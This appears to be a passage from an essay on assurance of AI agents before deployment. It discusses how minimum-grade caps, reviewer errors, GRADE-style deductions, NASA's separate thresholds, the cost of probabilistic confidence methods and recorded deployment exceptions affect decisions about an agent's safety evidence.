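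The effect is greatest when many dimensions tie for the lowest rating. If one dimension is Weak and fourteen are Moderate, marking a Moderate one as Weak leaves the cap at Weak, so the only single-step mistake that lowers the cap is marking the Weak one as Absent. Errors also lower the cap less often when they are correlated. If a harsh reviewer has a 10% chance of marking every dimension too low and otherwise marks none too low, the cap falls wrongly 10% of the time, however many dimensions there are.

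These errors are on the cautious side, but they are random, so they don't distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose 100 agents all deserve Moderate on fifteen dimensions, and 10 of them are unsafe for reasons that the evidence doesn't show. If the company requires Moderate, a single reviewer's mistakes block all but about 19 safe agents and 2 unsafe ones. The company loses most of the benefit of deployment, and about a tenth of the agents it deploys are still unsafe.

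An additional check can even raise the error rate among the items that pass. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an analysis of two successive checks in which the second misses every bad item the first missed and also rejects some good ones. The same bad items pass, but with fewer good ones, so they make up a larger share of the total.

Medical reviewers already grade in pairs. In *Effectiveness and safety of auricular therapy for polycystic ovary syndrome*, a review of a treatment applied to the ear, two reviewers independently assessed the certainty of the evidence for each outcome under GRADE and settled disagreements by discussion or, if necessary, by asking a third reviewer. The kappa values between 0.5 and 1.00 reported earlier for another GRADE review suggest that reviewers often disagree. However, a second reviewer doubles the grading work and helps less if both reviewers learned the same habits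 or rely on the same misleading document.

### Pressure on the list and on the grades

Grading errors give companies a reason to list fewer necessary dimensions. With a single reviewer, a company that lists three has a 73% chance of keeping the cap it deserves. A company with equally good evidence that lists fifteen has a 21% chance, even though it may well have thought harder about what could go wrong.

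Reviewers can reduce this temptation by requiring the same starting list for every claim of the same kind, so that a company gains nothing by being less thorough than its competitors. Some entries on the list will be irrelevant to a particular claim, and the company must then argue for removing them.

Pressure to raise grades is harder to detect. A reviewer who knows that a Weak grade will delay a launch may decide that a capability is "documented and plausible" after all, which is enough for Moderate. Singh and colleagues recommend separating roles, but they accept that an honest but biased interpretation can pass every technical check on the records. An organisation that requires Moderate could look for an unusual number of grades at that level and few just below it. This pattern could also arise innocently, because teams naturally stop work once they reach the requirement. Having an outsider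 regrade a sample would help show whether the grades had been inflated.

Publishing the full evidence profile makes generous grading easier to challenge, because a reader can compare each grade with the records behind it. Without a profile, weak evidence can go unnoticed, as Ghanem and Al-Bander show with the British government's risk toolkit for public-sector AI, published in September 2026. The toolkit includes testing by people independent of the project team as a way to treat a risk. A team can record that it applied this treatment and lower its risk score even if the testers use the same family of AI model as the agent and the operator can rewrite the logs. Readers could see these weaknesses if the team wrote the three audit grades beside each treatment, an addition Ghanem and Al-Bander describe as "three integers".

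Assigning those integers takes more work than writing them down, and publishing the profile has other drawbacks. A thief could learn where to start from a profile that shows Weak evidence on hostile instructions. A company may therefore want to give the full profile only to its reviewers and its regulator, and publish a shorter version. Busy readers may also go back to roughly averaging the ratings, so the cap should appear beside the profile.

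Raising the grades can also create risks for customers. Better evidence about an agent's actions usually requires keeping more records for longer, and those records may contain personal data. Ghanem and Al-Bander advise applying tamper-evidence only to the records that an opinion relies on, and limiting how long the company keeps them.

### How GRADE counts several small gaps

GRADE shows what happens when a field applies cautious grades for many years. In the review of ear treatments, the reviewers started each outcome at high certainty and lowered it for concerns about risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or publication bias. They assessed the risk of bias with RoB 2, a tool for judging randomised trials.

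As those reviewers describe it, this part of GRADE lowers the rating for concerns instead of taking a minimum. Good precision still can't make up for bias, but two moderate concerns can lower the rating further than one. This addresses the earlier objection that six Moderate grades leave more doubt than one, but it requires reviewers to treat a step down for imprecision as equal to a step down for bias.

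Deductions can leave very few high ratings. *Efficacy and Evidence Certainty of High‐Frequency rTMS for Cognitive Impairment*, a review of earlier analyses of magnetic brain stimulation, rated 54 outcomes:

| Certainty | Outcomes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1.9% |
| Moderate | 14 | 25.9% |
| Low | 17 | 31.5% |
| Very low | 22 | 40.7% |

A policy of acting only on moderate or high certainty would set aside 39 of the 54 outcomes. This is one treatment in one field, so it doesn't give a general rate, and the low ratings may be justified if the underlying studies were weak. Still, the example shows how a cautious scale can become less useful for decisions, because someone choosing among those 39 outcomes needs to know more than that their ratings are low.

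The review helps by listing its reasons for each rating. One outcome is rated moderate because of a suspected risk of bias, so the authors can look for better-conducted trials. But the review doesn't show how much each concern counted. Two outcomes are both marked down for imprecision and suspected risk of bias, yet one is rated low and the other very low. A company that lowers a grade should record the size of each deduction along with the reason.

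### Separate thresholds

NASA's work on simulations offers a different remedy. In *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, Blattnig, Green and colleagues describe a scale that distinguishes the rigour a project requires from the rigour it has achieved for each of several elements, some technical and some about how the project is run. A decision-maker can then see where a simulation falls short of what its intended use requires.

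NASA developed this work into a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009. The revision approved in March 2024 has 43 mandatory requirements, which projects can adapt to the risk, according to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a guide by the software company Validas. The standard's levels run from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. A model can reach level 4 for validation only if all its outputs compare favourably with data from the real system.

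For the company's agent, this approach would set a high requirement where failure is expensive and a lower one elsewhere. Suppose the agent will use prepaid cards and the company can tolerate some failed orders. The table compares two test campaigns.

| | Required | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Observability | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
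| Fidelity | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
| Cap under the minimum rule | | Weak | Moderate |
| Meets every requirement | | Yes | No |

The minimum favours campaign B, even though B's spending limit is less well tested and its failure would be worse for customers than any number of failed orders. Separate thresholds favour A. Singh and colleagues also say that the evidence a claim needs depends on the consequences of being wrong, and that a rough simulation may be enough for a claim used only for debugging.

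Separate thresholds also reduce the damage from grading errors. If a dimension is Strong where the claim requires only Moderate, grading it one step too low doesn't change the decision. When four of fifteen dimensions are exactly at their requirements and the rest are above, the chance that a grading error causes a wrongful refusal is 34%, compared with 79% when all fifteen are exactly at their requirements.

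The drawback is that the company replaces a simple rule with a set of thresholds and has to justify each one. If it sets them after seeing the grades, it can approve almost anything. It should still report campaign A's cap as Weak, because accepting weak evidence about fidelity doesn't make that evidence stronger.

The thresholds also have to be achievable. Ghanem and Al-Bander's provisional minimum for safety-critical systems requires a third party to appoint and pay the auditor. They acknowledge that such auditors barely exist for AI agents. Until that changes, requiring one amounts to a ban on deployment, and a regulator who intends a ban should say so. Even achievable thresholds don't let a surplus on one dimension make up for a deficit on another, which caused the reversals in the numerical model of audits.

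### The effort of calculating confidence instead

A company that finds the minimum too crude could calculate its confidence with one of the probabilistic methods described earlier. Practitioners have named the extra effort as a main obstacle to using these methods, and Graydon and Holloway found no evidence that the methods would scale to large arguments. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate how much work three of the methods require.

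They model an assurance case as a regular tree of claims with evidence at the ends. To choose a realistic size, they counted the parts of six published cases, including one for the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider and one for a medical ventilator. The six cases average 370 parts, and the closest tree in the model has 226 claims and 132 pieces of evidence.

The user has to rate each piece of evidence and then decide how confidence passes from each set of subclaims to the claim above. How many decisions this takes depends on the method:

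- A Bayesian network method from Hobbs and Lloyd needs one probability for each piece of evidence. At each step of the argument, the user chooses whether the claim needs all its subclaims or only one, assigns a weight to each subclaim and allows for doubt that none of them explains.
- A method from Idmessaoud and colleagues, based on a generalisation of probability called Dempster-Shafer theory, needs two ratings for each piece of evidence, one for how acceptable it is and one for how sure the user is. Each step also needs two settings for every subclaim and three for the claim.
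- Certus, Diemert and Weber's own language, needs one rating in words for each piece of evidence and a rule for each step.

Diemert and Weber assume that default settings are good enough for four out of five steps. They allow five minutes for each decision about evidence and half a minute for each decision about a step. The last column of the table follows from those assumptions.

| Method | Decisions | Hours in total | Hours spent rating evidence |
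|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 11 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 11 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 735 | 26 | 22 |

Most of the time goes into rating evidence, which anyone using a minimum would also have to do in some form. On these figures, Certus adds only about two hours and the Bayesian network about three. If rating a piece of evidence took an hour instead of five minutes, the total for either would be about 135 hours, of which the calculation would still take only two or three. Saving effort would then be a poor reason to prefer the minimum. Having a second reviewer for every piece of evidence would take far more time than using a more sophisticated calculation.

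The estimates are rough. Diemert and Weber chose the times by "intuition rather than empirical data", and five minutes seems very short for deciding whether a spending limit would withstand an attack. The model counts decisions but not how hard they are, and choosing a probability may take longer than choosing a word. Results for Certus also depend heavily on the defaults. If users had to write out the result for every combination of its nine levels at every step, they would make more than 10,000 decisions instead of 390. The paper is a workshop preprint, and Diemert works for a company that sells tools for managing assurance cases.

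Finding a good reason for each number is a larger burden, and the model leaves it out. Barrett and colleagues could multiply their seven confidence values in seconds but found the values hard to justify. A company that can't explain why its confidence in the spending limit is 0.6 and not 0.8 gains little from combining that number correctly with the rest.

### Recorded exceptions

Even with a well-designed rule, a company will sometimes have good reasons to deploy when the cap is below the requirement. If it has no procedure for this, people will be tempted to raise a grade or shorten the list, which would make the evidence look better than it is. A recorded exception changes the decision without changing the grades.

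In NASA's commercial crew programme, a company that can't or doesn't want to follow a NASA standard may write its own and submit it as equivalent, or ask for a variance. An approved variance can waive a requirement or change how the company has to meet it. NASA warns in its guidance that each approach makes it hard to assess whether the alternative meets the intent of the original standard.

For the company's agent, a useful exception would state the cap, the bottleneck, the reason for going ahead, and which manager accepts the risk. It would also set a limit on losses, an end date, and the test that would make the exception unnecessary. Suppose the company wants to use the agent before the holiday season but has only Weak evidence that the agent's results on the copied sites carry over to the real ones. It might allow orders of up to $50 at ten shops until the end of January, while its engineers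 compare the agent's performance on both sets of sites.

Exceptions weaken the rule if they become routine. A company that grants them for most of its deployments has in effect lowered its requirement, and should either defend the lower requirement or stop granting exceptions. Reporting the number of exceptions to someone outside the project lets that person see whether they are becoming routine.

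The outcomes are also worth recording, because exceptions are one of the few ways a company learns what happens below its usual threshold. Thirty comparable exceptions without a serious loss would be some evidence that the requirement is too strict. They would be weaker evidence than thirty deployments chosen at random, since managers ask for exceptions when they believe a system is safe, and the limits on losses may have prevented the harm. Shorter runs show very little, because a kind of deployment that goes badly one time in ten will still produce ten good results in a row about 35% of the time.
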